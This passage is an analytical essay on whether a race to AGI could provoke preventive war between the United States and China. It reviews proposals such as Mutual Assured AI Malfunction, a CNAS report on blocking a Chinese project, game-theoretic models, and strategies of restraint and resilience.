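States have sometimes attacked to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons and sometimes held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, because it expected a long and destructive war. Israel, the only state in its region thought to have nuclear weapons, bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, two countries that were much less able to retaliate. China today is more like the Soviet Union of 1949 than like Iraq or Syria, and it has a nuclear arsenal that the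 Soviet Union then lacked.

The revised version finds the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to adopt it. Clark concludes that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. This creates a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful the technology is could also persuade them that it is worth a war, but leaders who are kept ignorant might learn about it in the middle of a crisis.

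### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Some Americans think racing to AGI is the way to stay safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down when necessary to make its systems safe. Allison expects AI to be central to "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and writes that the United States can win.

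Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is also a case against it. It assumes that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. If both are true, China has every reason to stop an American project, by force if necessary. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a race to make great-power conflict more likely. They also think it would increase the risk of losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy.

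The risk of preventive war is a strong objection to racing for a decisive advantage in the expectation that China will stand by. Rendall and colleagues similarly criticize Aschenbrenner, who seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking such a war.

Supporters of a race could reply that they want AGI for its economic benefits, which do not require a decisive advantage. They could also argue that American leaders may believe in superintelligence while Chinese leaders do not, so China would not attack in time. Relying on that difference is risky because the US government would need Chinese leaders to stay mistaken while it publicly announced how much the race matters.

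Rendall and colleagues also question whether a race is underway. They see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and argue that talk of a race could push China to start one. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

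Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states would attack to prevent a rival's monopoly, and propose using that threat to keep the peace. They call their system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower could attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. They might secretly degrade training runs, or physically damage data centres if that failed. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous groups and staying competitive in AI.

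Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that the threat of attack is not credible if neither country can hit enough targets. They thought intelligence about a rival's progress was unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and they saw no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the attack. Each government would therefore watch the other with growing suspicion and might attack because of a misunderstanding.

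Hendrycks and colleagues say that sabotage would be relatively easy, and they may be right about a single training run. A threat to cause repeated delays could discourage a government even if nobody could destroy its whole programme. But weak evidence becomes a worse problem if the attacker would lose little by sabotage. By the rule in the discussion of nuclear programmes, a government should attack if its suspicion exceeds its losses from attacking divided by the harm it would prevent. If its losses from sabotage would be one twentieth of the harm that a rival's AGI would do, a suspicion of just over 5 percent is enough.

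Mazarr also objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side could retaliate after a first strike, which left little reason to launch one. Under MAIM, states would instead enforce the rules by striking first. To obey those rules, a government would have to know which projects its rival would tolerate, but Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event.

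Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the same rivalry using game theory. In his first model, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate. But each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated interaction and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation on limiting the spread of AGI becomes possible when Root adds risks that could harm both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

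Repetition usually makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other later for cheating. That threat no longer deters cheating if one side might win outright before it can be punished. Root's result also depends on a side gaining more from sabotage than it loses. If the victim could retaliate heavily, sabotage would no longer be the best response to everything the other side might do, so the game would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

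### Planning to stop a Chinese project

The CNAS report, published in August 2026, considers the opposite danger from an American point of view. Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. He recommends that American officials rehearse a scenario to work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. He also advises the government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

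TechRadar quotes parts of the report that discuss sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but he calls missile and bomb strikes the most dangerous option, with the highest risk of escalation. TechRadar's headline about bombing Chinese data centres therefore makes his position sound more aggressive than the quoted passages do. But when he presented the report in September, he went beyond listing options and urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to a Chinese-language Canadian news site relaying the South China Morning Post.

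The arms analyst William Hartung objected that it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared talk of strikes on civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also noted that a founder of CNAS later became a senior White House official, and warned that such ideas could become policy.

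A government can reasonably plan for an emergency without intending to cause one, and a think tank doesn't speak for the United States. But the Chinese reaction shows a drawback of such planning. Chinese officials who had dismissed AGI might take it more seriously after learning that Americans were discussing war over it.

Exercises with language models cannot replace exercises with officials. Kenneth Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises. The results show how language models reason when told that a power transition is underway, but they are not evidence about governments. The models were presumably trained on a good deal of writing about rising powers and war, and unlike officials, they have no country to lose. Rendall and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Payne that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban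 missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

### Restraint and its two problems

Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint, meaning it would decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries even if it gains very powerful AI. China would have much less reason to attack if it believed this, but convincing it would be difficult.

They identify two problems with American promises to reassure China. The power-shift problem is the commitment problem, because a promise that the United States makes while China can still resist may not bind it once China no longer can. The type-shift problem is that a president who sincerely wants to reassure China could be succeeded by one who does not.

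In the bargaining model, a promise of restraint helps only if it is backed by measures that reduce the expected shift in power or make it costly for the United States to use its new strength. For example, the United States could limit its most threatening military uses of AI, or give China enough access to the technology to limit the shift in power. If such measures kept the American chance of victory from rising above 0.55, the left side of the inequality would be at most (0.9 × 0.55) − 0.5 = −0.005, and China would not attack even if war were costless. But the United States would have given up most of the military advantage it hoped to gain.

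Checking such limits would also be hard. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because AI's civilian and military uses are often technically identical. Inspectors would have to look into both countries' military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. But a military system that is easy to identify could still be powerful enough to frighten a rival.

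A US promise not to use a decisive advantage could increase Chinese alarm at first, because it would imply that the United States expected to have one. This matters most if Chinese leaders still doubt that an American breakthrough is likely, and much less if they already fear one.

### Resilience as a substitute for trust

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose an approach that depends less on trust. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep the government's options open however the technology develops. It is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

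Resilience makes an attack less useful. In the earlier example, a one-year delay was worth 0.36 units to China if the attack was certain to succeed. If dispersed and protected data centres cut the chance of success to a quarter, the attack would be worth only 0.09 units. Preparations against a rival's new weapons also help, because they reduce how much the balance of power shifts if the rival builds AGI first. The United States can do both without an agreement with China.

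But protecting American data centres does not make American AGI any less threatening to China. If China expected the centres to be well protected in two years, it would also have a reason to attack before then. More sites also mean more places where a spy could steal a model, and spare capacity costs money that companies would rather spend on training. These objections seem manageable if protection improves gradually and begins well before anyone expects AGI, but they become more serious if a government waits until a breakthrough looks close.

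Mazarr combines resilience with restraint in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for cyberattacks and other dangers from AI. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

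Mazarr's strategy is easier to sustain than one that requires repeated threats of war, but it depends on his forecast that AI will advance gradually. If neither country can safely fall behind, each may also interpret the other's investment as an attempt to pull ahead. Better intelligence could correct that impression or confirm it. In either case, resilience makes sabotage and accidents less damaging, even if he is wrong about how quickly superintelligence will arrive.
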